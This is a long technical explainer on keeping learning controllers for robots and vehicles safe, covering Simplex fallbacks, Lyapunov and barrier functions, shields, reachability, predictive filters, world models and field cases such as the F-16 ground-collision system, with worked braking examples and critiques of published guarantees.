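A formula gives the stopping distance of a vehicle on a straight road, but no such formula exists for a walking robot. Engineers often use a Lyapunov function instead, which assigns each state x a number V(x) that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises while the fallback is in control. The energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction behaves this way, so the ball never climbs higher than its release point. Because V(x) never rises, a system that starts in the set of states with V(x) ≤ 1 stays in that set while the fallback is in control. If the set contains no failures, it is part of the recoverable set.

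The usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the target. The states with xᵀPx ≤ 1 form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two variables.

Suppose the vehicle can also reverse, and its fallback tries to park it 34 m from the wall. Let e be the number of metres by which it has passed the parking point and v its speed towards the wall, so that x = (e, v). The fallback commands the acceleration a = −0.09e − 0.4v. Take

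V = 0.0009e² + 0.01v²

The rate of change of V is 0.0018ev + 0.02va. Substituting the fallback's command for a cancels the ev terms and leaves −0.008v², which is never positive, so V cannot rise. The limit V ≤ 1 keeps e below 33.4 m, so the vehicle never reaches the wall. The strongest acceleration that the fallback commands anywhere in the ellipse is exactly 5 m/s², which the brakes can deliver.

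The ellipse is safe but smaller than it needs to be. At the parking point it allows speeds of at most 10 m/s, although full braking from 18 m/s could stop the vehicle within 34 m. Engineers therefore use a computer to search for the P that gives the largest ellipsoid within the safety limits.

The proof relies on a description of the whole machine. The model of the plant must be right, so a heavy trailer would invalidate the calculation above. The sensors have to report the true distance and speed, or at least stay within a known error, and the actuators must deliver the commanded force in time. Disturbances such as wind or a slope need a limit too. A common form of the proof shows that in each time step

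V(next) ≤ αV(now) + w

where α is below 1 and w is the most that disturbances and model errors can add. A system that starts with V ≤ 1 stays there if w ≤ 1 − α. With α = 0.9, they may add up to 0.1 per step. Nothing in the proof covers a larger disturbance.

### When the learned controller gets control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control until a person re-enabled the other controller. This is safe, but it stops data collection, so a system that keeps learning needs a rule for handing control back.

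Returning control to the learned controller as soon as the state is recoverable again leads to rapid switching. Suppose the rule assumes braking at 4 m/s² but the brakes deliver 5 m/s². The fallback takes over at 14.5 m and brakes. When the vehicle has slowed to 6.8 m/s, it has 7.1 m left, which is just enough to stop under the rule. If the learned controller regains control there and holds that speed, the fallback has to take over again immediately. If the rule requires 2 m of extra room before the handover, the fallback keeps control until the vehicle has slowed to 2 m/s.

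Phan and colleagues use such a margin for a simulated rover. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle, and returns control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. For a simulated insulin pump, they simulate the learned controller for several steps and return control to it only if it would not trigger another takeover. Neither rule can make the system unsafe, because the monitor still checks every action. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024), the fallback stays in control for a set time, which moves the system well inside the safe region and gives the learner a longer recording of the recovery.

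### Learning behind the fallback

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) builds on Sha's architecture to train a controller on the machine itself. Its "student" is a reinforcement-learning agent, and its "teacher" is a fallback controller derived from physics.

The safety limits define an outer region. Multiplying each limit by a number η below 1 gives an inner region, where the student acts and learns by trial and error, and leaves a buffer zone between the two. When the state reaches the edge of the inner region, the teacher takes over, and it returns control once the state is back inside. If a robot's body may rise or sink by 12 cm and η is 0.6, the teacher takes over at 7.2 cm.

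At each takeover, the teacher updates its model of the machine from the latest sensor readings and computes a new feedback rule for the situation. The simulated quadruped in the study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, while the computation took about 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 36 on a common robot computer and 150 on a Raspberry Pi. The buffer zone has to allow for this delay, as the extra 2 m did for the vehicle.

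The system keeps the student's experience and the teacher's experience in separate stores. At each training step it draws a batch of L examples, and the number from the teacher's store is

min{L, ⌈L · (ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂)⌉}

V(s) is again sᵀPs, this time for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safety limits. Training gives more weight to recoveries the closer the system is to that ellipsoid's edge. Without this weighting, the rare moments near the edge could have almost no effect on training compared with thousands of uneventful ones.

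The strength of the effect depends on the two constants. On a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, ρ₁ was 10 and ρ₂ was 0.1, so the teacher supplied about a tenth of the batch at the centre and all of it once V reached 0.09. On the simulated quadruped, ρ₁ was 0.01 and ρ₂ was 0.05, so the teacher's share of a batch of 512 rose only from 26 examples at the centre to 31 at the edge.

The team first trained a controller for a four-legged robot in simulation at 0.6 m/s, then let it continue learning on the real robot indoors at 0.35 m/s. Real-DRL kept the real robot within its limits, but Phy-DRL, a rival method also trained in the simulator, did not. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the researchers switched off the teacher, and the student stayed safe by itself. With the teacher back on, the robot also coped with kicks, sideways pushes, a load of about 1.8 kg dropped on its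 back, and an unplanned computing fault.

In simulation, a second quadruped had to cross uneven, icy ground with obstacles. Four other learning systems, including a version of Neural Simplex, fell or hit something. Only Real-DRL and its teacher running by itself completed the course. The learned controller took 45 seconds, compared with the teacher's 56, and used 19% less energy. On the simulated cart-pole, the teacher rarely stepped in after episode 50. In a cart-pole test under conditions that made up only 10% of training, a student trained with weighted sampling stayed safer than one trained without it.

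These results are encouraging, but they do not include a measured failure rate. Mao and colleagues support their claims about the real robot with plots and videos and do not say how many trials they ran.

The published settings for the real robot also fail to meet the conditions of the safety theorem. The paper gives η as 0.6 in one place and 0.3 in another. With 0.6, the teacher takes over at 60% of a limit and steers towards a point at 18% of it. The theorem covers states up to 30 percentage points from that target, or 48% of the limit, so the teacher takes over outside the region where the proof applies. With 0.3, the theorem covers the takeover point, but the settings fail a second condition, which ensures that the teacher can bring the robot back despite model errors. That condition requires a quantity to stay below 0.49, and it comes to 0.77. The settings for the simulated quadruped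 fail the first condition too, while those for the cart-pole meet both. The cause may be a misprint, and it does not change how the robots behaved. The quadruped controllers did well in tests, but the proof does not cover them with the settings as published.

### What the learner should remember of a takeover

A takeover produces useful records of both the action that made it necessary and the recovery that followed. Real-DRL's published algorithm saves the teacher's recovery in one of its two stores, but doesn't save the student's action that took the robot out of the inner region. Cao and colleagues replace the student's unsafe action with the teacher's correction. Neural Simplex instead stores the rejected action with a large penalty and never trains on the fallback's actions, because a learner that copied the fallback might become equally slow and cautious.

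Neural Simplex can train the learned controller on bad actions without carrying them out. While the fallback is in control, the learned controller continues to propose actions, and a simulator predicts the state each would have led to one step later. The system retrains the learned controller on these predictions until the learned controller regains control. The examples of danger therefore depend on the simulator's accuracy. If it overestimates how well a vehicle's brakes work, for example, some unrecoverable actions will be labelled harmless in the training data.

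Phan and colleagues tested this on the rover, which had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and these takeovers led to about 71,000 updates. The team then tested the controller without the fallback from 1,000 starting points.

| Result in 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
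| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Extending the ordinary training by three million examples helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations where this controller had gone wrong. The insulin study deliberately started with a poorly trained controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. Both studies ran entirely in simulation, where the monitor's model matched the simulated plant.

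Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2022) tried a looser version of the idea on a real quadruped robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*. A learner controlled the robot until it was about to leave a safe set of states. A recovery policy then took over and returned control when an approximate model predicted no further violation. The robot learned to walk with less energy, to place its feet in a narrow line and to balance on two legs. It fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. In simulation, the method led to about 49% fewer falls on average than the methods it was compared with.

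The recovery policy evidently did not prevent every fall, since its model of the robot was only approximate. One fall every half hour is acceptable for a small robot on a soft floor. Reporting the fall rate is more informative than claiming perfect safety without a count, because anyone planning a similar project can use the rate to estimate how much damage to expect.

### A fallback in service on fighter aircraft

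The fallback controller with the longest record of daily use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to use on its F-16 fighters in 2014. Here the pilot is the controller that nobody can verify, and may become disoriented or lose consciousness in a hard turn. The system continually predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

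According to Air Force figures quoted by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, flying into the ground accounted for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. By 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. Investigators can identify these saves fairly well from flight data, because an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would clearly have crashed. The count is not a success rate, because it leaves out accidents the system failed to prevent.

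The designers ranked their requirements in an unusual order. The system must first do no harm, then not hinder the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. It therefore pulls up later than an alert pilot would, because pilots would soon switch off a fallback that interrupted low flying too often. The task also suits the method well because there is one main hazard, engineers know the aircraft's motion in detail, and the terrain is mapped and doesn't move.

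ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned this pattern into a general practice for aircraft in its standard F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021. The standard allows an aircraft to contain a complex function, such as a learned controller, that its developers cannot assure by the usual methods, if a runtime assurance system keeps the function's behaviour within set bounds. The developers have to assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions to a level that matches the hazard, check the monitor's inputs, and show that the monitor reacts early enough for the recovery to succeed. The standard leaves them to choose the bounds and recovery manoeuvres, which is much of the difficulty.

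### Whether the safety argument can rest on the fallback alone

If the fallback really makes the learned controller irrelevant to safety, a team can retrain or replace that controller every day without a new safety review. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft from September 2026, work out when this is true. The learned controller must have no way to reach the actuators except through the monitor. The monitor must also determine a whole set of permitted actions that contains no unsafe one. The probability of any violation during a run is then at most

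p_state + Σ p_check + p_proof

The first term is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range of possible states that the monitor computes. The second is the sum, over all time steps, of the probability that the monitor miscalculates the permitted set. The third is the probability that the proof about the fallback does not hold in reality. The learned controller does not appear in the formula, so the bound remains valid even if someone replaces that controller with a hostile one mid-run.

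Checking proposals one at a time is not enough if the check can be wrong. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions, and a learned controller proposes only unsafe actions until one is accepted. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty. Systems that plan by sampling many candidates normally retry, so this can happen without hostile intent.

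In the classic Simplex setting, the monitor knows the exact state and follows a fixed calculation, so the first two terms are zero and only the third matters. The theory is persuasive about what engineers can leave out of the argument, but the remaining terms are hard to make small.

The monitor and fallback often use the same sensors as the learned controller, so one sensing error can mislead all three. If a camera system places a glass wall at 25 m when it is 12 m away, the learned controller keeps its speed and the monitor approves. In the Tempe crash, a braking rule based on the Uber software's prediction of the pedestrian's path would also have reacted late. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose networks. They warn that perception errors carry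 over into the description of the world that later components depend on, and want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. Giving the monitor a separate sensor helps more, provided that sensor does not fail in the same conditions.

**States that look alike.** Some dangers do not show up clearly in any sensor. Suppose the vehicle is 13 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the learned controller proposes to keep its speed for another tenth of a second. On a dry road with b = 5 m/s² this is recoverable, but on a wet one with b = 4 m/s² it is not. Let r be the probability that the monitor accepts the action on the wet road, and m the probability that it refuses it on the dry one. If no pattern of sensor readings differs in probability between the two roads by more than δ, the monitor's decisions cannot differ by more than δ either. So 1 − m ≤ r + δ, or

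r + m + δ ≥ 1

With δ = 0.2 and a tolerated risk of r = 0.01, the monitor must refuse the action on at least 79% of the occasions when it would have been safe. No monitor can do better with the same information. Wan and colleagues point out that the designers can still rule out wet roads in advance, permit only actions that are safe on both surfaces, or hand control to the fallback.

**A wrong model of the plant.** Mao and colleagues compared their teacher with one whose model stayed fixed, on simulated ground strewn with stones. Only the version that updated its model kept the robot safe. They also estimate the model's error from the latest measurements and add a correction when the error exceeds the assumed limit. This works for changes that have already affected the machine, but not for ice a few metres ahead. If the fallback takes over at 14.5 m and brakes at 5 m/s², but the last 10 m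 are icy and allow only 2.5 m/s², the vehicle hits the wall at 5 m/s, even though the measurements up to the edge of the ice would have matched the model.

**Places where stopping is dangerous.** A proof that the vehicle will stop before the wall is of little use if the vehicle stops on a railway line. Suppose tracks begin 6 m ahead and end 14 m ahead. Full braking from 10 m/s leaves the front of the vehicle at 10 m, on the tracks. If the vehicle is 4 m long, it can clear them by keeping its speed for 0.8 seconds and then braking, so that its front stops at 18 m. The fallback then has to recognise a crossing and choose between two manoeuvres, which makes it harder to verify. In the insulin study, the fallback switches off the pump, which prevents dangerously low blood sugar but can let blood sugar rise too high. The study's definition of a recoverable state covers only the danger of low blood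 sugar.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a manoeuvre meant to be safe can cause harm. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 m. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions but was wrong here, so the car's fallback behaviour needed a safety argument as well as its learned parts.

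### Taking over later

Fallbacks can also intervene too often. If a vehicle's rule has to cover a surface with b = 2.5 m/s², the fallback takes over at 22 m on every road, although 12 m would be enough on a dry one. The learner then collects no experience of its own at that speed between 22 m and 12 m, the range that matters most.

Many designers let the learned controller continue as long as a simulation of its next moments shows no failure. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can be unsafe. If the monitor looks half a second ahead, a vehicle heading for a wall at 10 m/s keeps its speed until the wall is 5 m away. The fallback then takes over too late, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 7 m/s even if braking starts immediately. Switching at the edge of the recoverable set avoids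 this, but it also interrupts a learned controller that would have stayed safe, for example by turning into a side road when the fallback can only brake.

One approach treats the choice of controller as a learning problem. An agent earns a reward for each step in which the untrusted controller acts, and any failure brings a penalty large enough to make the run's total negative. If a run has 100 steps and each can earn 1, a penalty of 101 is enough. When the plant is deterministic, a fixed switching rule produces exactly one run from a given start, and if that run's total is not negative, it contained no failure. In most simulated aircraft scenarios with obstacles and a leader to follow, the learned rule used the untrusted controller considerably more than existing rules did.

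This meets the objection for a finished controller, if the simulation is accurate, but it is less suitable while the controller is still learning. The rule of Miller and colleagues is safe because it has adapted to what one controller does in each state, and after the next update that controller may no longer turn into the side road. A rule based on the fallback's recoverable set doesn't depend on what the learning controller does, so its extra caution is justified during training. Designers can make this rule less cautious without giving up the proof by measuring more. For example, a vehicle that reliably detects a dry road can use 12 m there and keep 22 m for surfaces it cannot identify.

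## Filters that check every action

A Simplex fallback takes all control away from the learned controller, often earlier than a dry road requires. A safety filter interferes less. It checks every action that the learner proposes, passes the safe ones unchanged, and replaces each unsafe one with the safe action a that minimises

‖a − a_learner‖

If the vehicle currently has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, the filter accepts a proposal of 3 m/s² from the learner but raises a proposal of 1 m/s² to 2.5 m/s², without changing the steering. The learner can therefore keep acting and collecting data close to the edge of the recoverable set.

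The hard part is working out which actions are safe. There are four main ways to do it.

### Shields built from a finite model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes the world as a finite set of states and specifies which states each action can lead to. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. Before learning starts, an algorithm removes every failure state, then repeatedly removes any state in which every available action could lead to a removed state, until no such states are left. The filter, called a shield, permits an action only if all its possible results are among the remaining states.

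Suppose a model of the vehicle divides the road into 5 m cells, allows speeds of 0, 5 and 10 m/s, and makes one decision per second. A braking vehicle travels for one second at its old speed, then slows by 5 m/s. At 5 m/s it moves one cell before stopping, so it has to be at least two cells from the wall. At 10 m/s it moves two cells before slowing to 5 m/s and must then still be two cells away, so the algorithm removes every state at 10 m/s that is closer than 20 m. The shield lets a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s keep its speed when it is 30 m from the wall but makes it brake at 25 m.

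The real vehicle needs only 10 m to stop, and the extra margin comes from the coarse cells. Finer cells reduce this margin but add states. A model with 200 distances and 50 speeds has 10,000 states, and a second vehicle with its own distance and speed raises this to 100 million. Within the model, no sequence of permitted actions can end in failure, but this guarantee holds for the real system only if the model includes everything that can happen to that system.

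### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the list of states with a formula, h(s), which is zero or positive in the states that the filter protects and negative outside them. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge h can fall quickly, but at the edge it cannot fall, so it never becomes negative.

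For the vehicle, h = d − v²/(2b) is the distance that would remain after full braking. If a is the acceleration towards the wall, d changes at the rate −v and v changes at the rate a, so

ḣ = −v − va/b

Substituting this into the condition and solving for a gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits:

a ≤ −b(1 − αh/v)

The table shows this limit for v = 10 m/s and b = 5 m/s².

| Distance to the wall | h | Limit on a with α = 0.5 | Limit on a with α = 2 |
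|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | +2.5 m/s² | +25 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 | +15 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | +5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | −3.75 m/s² | 0 |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With α = 0.5, the vehicle must start braking gently once it is closer than 30 m. With α = 2, it can keep its speed until 15 m but must then brake much harder. Both settings are safe if b is correct and the filter acts without delay, so the designer can choose between early, smooth corrections and late, hard ones.

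The guarantee requires that every protected state has an available action that satisfies the condition. Full braking always satisfies it here because it makes ḣ equal to zero. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* that the calculation has a closed-form solution when the command enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes it fast enough to use during operation.

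Finding a valid h is harder. In a simulation of one car following another, Capone and colleagues use h = d − 1.8v, which keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. If the vehicle is instead approaching a wall at 10 m/s from 18 m away, h = 0. Even full braking then makes h fall by 1 m per second, so no available action satisfies the condition, although the vehicle could stop 8 m from the wall.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

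Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the recoverable set, so the designer does not have to guess a formula for it. It treats control as a game against a disturbance, such as wind or a slippery surface, that always does the worst it can within a stated range. Let l(s) be the distance from failure, with negative values inside the failure set. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over controllers, min over disturbances, of the smallest l along the run

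The controller can avoid failure from every state with V(s) > 0. A computer finds V by solving a partial differential equation on a grid of states. If the vehicle's brakes may deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², the result is V = d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. At 10 m/s, the edge of the safe region is therefore 12.5 m from the wall.

The basic version of this filter lets the learner do anything until the state reaches the edge, and then applies the controller's best action from the game. This restricts the learner as little as possible but makes the corrections abrupt. The guarantee covers every disturbance in the stated range, including ones that never occurred in the data.

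The main drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable, a grid for the vehicle's distance and speed has 10,000 points, but one for a drone described by 12 variables would have 10²⁴. Engineers therefore apply the method to simplified models and have to treat whatever the simplification leaves out as part of the disturbance.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter looks for a safe way out after each proposed action, so it does not need to know the whole recoverable set in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) developed it for non-linear machines in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*. At every step, the filter searches for a plan of N actions, v₀ to v_{N−1}, that minimises

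‖a_learner − v₀‖²

The plan must keep every predicted state within the safety limits and use only actions that the machine can carry out. It must also end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the vehicle, this could be all states in which it is stopped in front of the wall.

Suppose the vehicle makes ten decisions per second and the learner proposes to keep its speed of 10 m/s. At 13 m from the wall, the filter accepts this. At 10.5 m, keeping that speed for another tenth of a second would make a collision unavoidable, so the filter applies the mildest braking for that step that still leaves enough room to stop, about 2.5 m/s².

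The system carries out only the first action of each plan, and the filter then searches for a new plan. If that search fails, the system can follow the rest of the old plan, which still leads to the terminal set. The system therefore stays safe at every later step if the first search succeeded and the model is accurate.

The plan also has to be long enough for the vehicle to stop. With a one-second plan, the filter can accept only states from which the vehicle can stop within a second, which limits its speed to about 5 m/s. Longer plans take more computation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) report that computation in their version grows with the cube of the plan's length, so doubling the length takes eight times as much.

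### Widening a filter with the data it lets through

All four kinds of filter rely on a model of how the machine responds to commands, and this model is often poor at the start. A filter can begin with cautious assumptions and relax them as data arrive. If measurements show that a vehicle's brakes can always deliver at least 4 m/s² of deceleration, the filter no longer has to assume 2.5 m/s². The measurements have to include hard braking, because gentle braking doesn't reveal the maximum deceleration.

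Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2018) tested such a filter on a real quadrotor in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. They combined reachability with a Gaussian process, the statistical model behind SafeOpt. The Gaussian process used flight data to estimate how far the quadrotor's behaviour departed from their equations. A narrower estimate gives a larger safe set. The system also compared new measurements with the estimate and intervened earlier when they disagreed.

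The quadrotor learned a suitable controller by trial and error without crashing, although the safety calculation treated it as a point mass. When the researchers created a strong disturbance during flight, the quadrotor moved safely away from it. The experiment shows that a very simple model can be enough for a filter on real hardware. However, the check on new measurements, like the error estimate of Mao and colleagues, responds only once a disturbance has begun to affect the machine.

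Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, widened a barrier-function filter in a similar way. In discrete time steps, their condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − η)h(now)

so h may lose at most the share η in each step. With ten steps per second, η = 0.05 roughly corresponds to α = 0.5. A Gaussian process estimates the part of the machine's motion that the initial model gets wrong, and the filter assumes the worst value within k standard deviations of this estimate. As data accumulate, the range narrows and the filter permits more.

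The team tested the filter with two standard learning algorithms in simulation. In one task, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the filter started with a model whose values for the pendulum's mass and length were 40% too high. In the other, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep 2 m from its neighbours. With the filter, neither algorithm ever broke these limits during training. Without it, almost all car-following trials had collisions, even late in training. In the first round, the filter had to hold the pendulum near the edge of the safe region. By the last round, it no longer intervened because the policy had learned to stay inside.

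The stated guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Cheng and colleagues give the example of k = 2, which yields 95% confidence, but as with β = 2 in SafeOpt, that confidence does not extend to a whole training run. They also assume a valid safe region is given, which they say is hard to compute.

Gronauer and colleagues need less to start with. They first collect 8,000 samples using a simple controller that is safe but performs poorly. This would take less than three minutes on a real machine at 50 measurements per second. They then train five small neural networks on these data to predict the machine's motion and the uncertainty in that motion. The filter accepts a plan only if all five networks predict that the machine will stay within the limits and end in the terminal set.

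At first, the terminal set contains only the region where runs begin. During training, the algorithm expands it to the convex hull of the states from which the filter has found a plan, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. It uses the hull from an earlier stage of training, so that a recent error in the networks does not immediately enlarge the set. In tests on a pendulum, using an older hull reduced violations but also lowered the reward.

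This partly solves the circular problem of learning about danger, because the filter doesn't need any recorded failures. The team trained two of the comparison methods, including the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, on initial data that deliberately included violations. The new filter still had fewer violations than the other methods in most of the four simulated tasks. Adding a rough physical model, whose parameters were off by 20%, reduced violations by about another factor of ten, to zero for the pendulum and almost zero for a drone.

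But the filter did not prevent every failure. Its guarantee assumes that the networks' predictions capture the machine's real motion, which the team acknowledges is a strong assumption outside the region covered by data. On a cart that balances a pole, the growing terminal set soon included states from which the controller could not yet recover. The method also assumes that the safe region has no dents or holes, so it could not represent a road with a pillar in the middle. To keep the computation manageable, the team limited the hidden layers of its networks to 20 neurons and constrained at most two state variables.

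### When no correction is good enough

A filter may find that no available action satisfies its condition. For example, suppose h is calculated with b = 5 m/s², but the wet road allows only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, full braking makes h fall by 2 m per second. With α = 0.5, this satisfies the condition only while h is at least 4 m, so no action satisfies it closer than 14 m from the wall. The vehicle can still avoid the wall from as close as 12.5 m by braking fully, but the filter can no longer use the condition to choose that action.

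Cheng and colleagues let the filter break its condition by an amount ε, with a very large penalty on ε to keep the violation as small as possible. If ε never exceeds a maximum ε_max, h stays above −ε_max/η. With η = 0.05, even a violation of 0.1 m per step allows h to fall to −2 m, so the vehicle could hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

When a predictive filter's search for a new plan fails, it can continue with its previous one. In experiments by Gronauer and colleagues, the search failed in 0 to 2% of time steps in most cases, but in up to about 39% with a two-jointed arm. One failure can lead to more, and the old plan eventually runs out. After N failures in a row, the filter treats the safety limits as strong preferences instead of requirements, so safety is no longer guaranteed.

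Capone and colleagues point out that most work on this problem assumes a safe backup controller. They offer an alternative for cases where the filter fails because the model is too uncertain. Their filter is given h but may start without a model of how the machine responds to commands. It uses a Gaussian process, fitted to its measurements, to compute a lower and an upper bound on ḣ for every command. As long as some command's lower bound exceeds −αh + ε/2, where ε is now a safety margin, the filter corrects the learner's actions as usual. Otherwise it applies the command with the highest upper bound, measures the response, updates the model and checks again.

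Suppose h may fall by at most 1 m per second. Command A would change h by between −3 and +1 m per second, and command B by between −2 and +4. Neither is certain to stay within the limit, so the algorithm tries B. If the measurement narrows B's range to between +0.5 and +1.5, the filter has a safe command again. If B makes h fall too fast, the vehicle loses some of its margin during one measurement interval, but the model improves.

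Capone and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and that it needs only a finite number of exploratory measurements. Their main conditions are:

- In every state, some command can keep ḣ at −αh + ε or higher.
- The system starts far enough inside the safe region that αh is at least ε.
- The designer knows limits on how fast the state can change, how steeply h varies and how large the measurement noise is, and an upper bound on the norm of the unknown dynamics.
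- Measurements follow each other quickly enough for the model to become accurate before the system reaches the edge.

The formula h = d − v²/(2b) fails the first condition, because at the edge even full braking only keeps h constant. A designer could instead compute h with b = 4 m/s² for brakes that deliver 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, full braking would then raise h by 2.5 m per second. Fiedler and colleagues found that nobody can derive the bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

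The timing condition is also hard to meet. If the vehicle explores at 10 m/s and happens to accelerate at 5 m/s² instead of braking, h = d − v²/(2b) falls by 20 m per second. If h can fall by only 1 m and the vehicle needs 1,000 measurements, it must take them all within 0.05 seconds, a rate of 20,000 per second. The theorem as printed sets a minimum interval between measurements, but the explanation that follows it and the simulations both require short intervals.

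In those simulations, with 100,000 measurements per second, a car-following system no longer needed to explore after about 6 seconds and a quadrotor after about 2. Neither left its safe region. At lower measurement rates, some runs failed, though fewer than when commands were chosen at random. The method has not replaced backup controllers on real machines, and it requires a lot of prior knowledge, because a valid h already describes where the machine can recover.

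### Cameras and learned world models

The filters described so far receive quantities such as distance and speed, but many recent robots work mainly from camera images. One approach is to train a world model, a network that compresses the images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change that state. A filter or planner can then work with latent states.

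The compression may discard the information that safety depends on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that a model that predicts rewards may not distinguish between two situations that require different actions to stay safe. In their example, a robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle. If the latent state loses the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. This can happen even when the model's average accuracy is high, because a planner, like the maximization step in offline learning, tends to choose actions whose value is overestimated.

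*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows for the model's errors. Its system plans its own actions instead of correcting a learner's, but it also has to keep predicted states safe. The team uses conformal prediction to set a limit on the errors. They run the world model on recorded transitions kept out of training, measure each prediction error relative to the expected uncertainty, and use a high quantile as the limit. The planner then computes all the latent states that errors within the limit could produce, and requires every one of them to be safe.

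If a plan has T steps and a total allowed failure probability of δ, each step is allowed a failure probability of δ/T. With T = 20 and δ = 0.05, the limit must cover 99.75% of errors, which requires at least 399 recorded transitions. A separate network judges whether a latent state is safe. The team trained it on simulator images of both safe and forbidden arrangements, so the robot did not have to fail to provide unsafe examples.

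The table shows the percentage of simulated runs that broke no safety constraint.

| Task | Planner of Nath and colleagues | Similar planner without the allowance for errors | Filter with a learned approximation of reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a two-jointed arm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carrying a cube below a height limit | 94.29% | 30.56% | 0% |
| Moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69.44% | 37.14% |

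The large differences in the cube and rope tasks are good evidence that the allowance for errors helps. The absolute rates are less certain, because each figure for the new planner comes from 35 runs, and a planner with a failure rate of about 8% could still complete 35 runs without a violation. The planner also took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, and in that time the vehicle would travel 3.6 to 6.5 m at 10 m/s. On real robot arms, the team tested only the version without safety constraints.

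The guarantee here is statistical rather than a worst-case proof. For the wall, the barrier condition covers every situation in which the brakes deliver at least b, including new ones. Conformal prediction limits only how often errors exceed a threshold, and only if the errors during use are exchangeable with those in the recordings, which roughly means that they come from the same source. New lighting can break this assumption, and so can the planner if it leads the robot into situations that are rare in the recordings. The stated probability covers only errors in predicting the latent state, so errors of the network that judges safety need a separate allowance.

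In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) present a robot controller whose safety argument does not rely on camera images. A large network converts the images and instructions into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines these numbers with readings from a simple safety sensor, such as a laser distance sensor, and chooses the action. The team verifies only the small network, for every list of numbers it could receive. In the verified region, a mistake by the large network therefore cannot make the small one choose a forbidden action. Outside that region, a shield checks each action as the robot runs.

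For a simulated indoor robot with 11 laser beams, the verification covered 78.9% of the possible inputs and took about 25 minutes. With the shield, the robot had no violations in the simulated tests. A real robot with the shield then completed 61.1% of 18 runs and had no collisions in any of the 18. With the shield off, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. Zero collisions in 18 runs is encouraging, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 15%.

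Corsi and colleagues used sampling to verify the region they call provably safe. In the main simulations, they aimed for 99.99% confidence that violations make up at most 0.5% of the region's volume. A robot visits some inputs more often than others, and the paper's bound on the violation rate grows with the highest concentration of visits. If the robot visits some inputs 50 times as often as it would under a uniform spread, the bound for the indoor task rises from about 0.4% to about 20%.

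The verification also checks only whether the network obeys the stated rules. If a rule forbids driving forward when a beam measures a short distance, the network can obey it and still hit a chair leg that stands between two beams. Some dangers do not appear in distance readings. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass near the edge of a table, which a robot can recognise as a hazard only by interpreting the camera image.

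## How safeguards change the data that are collected

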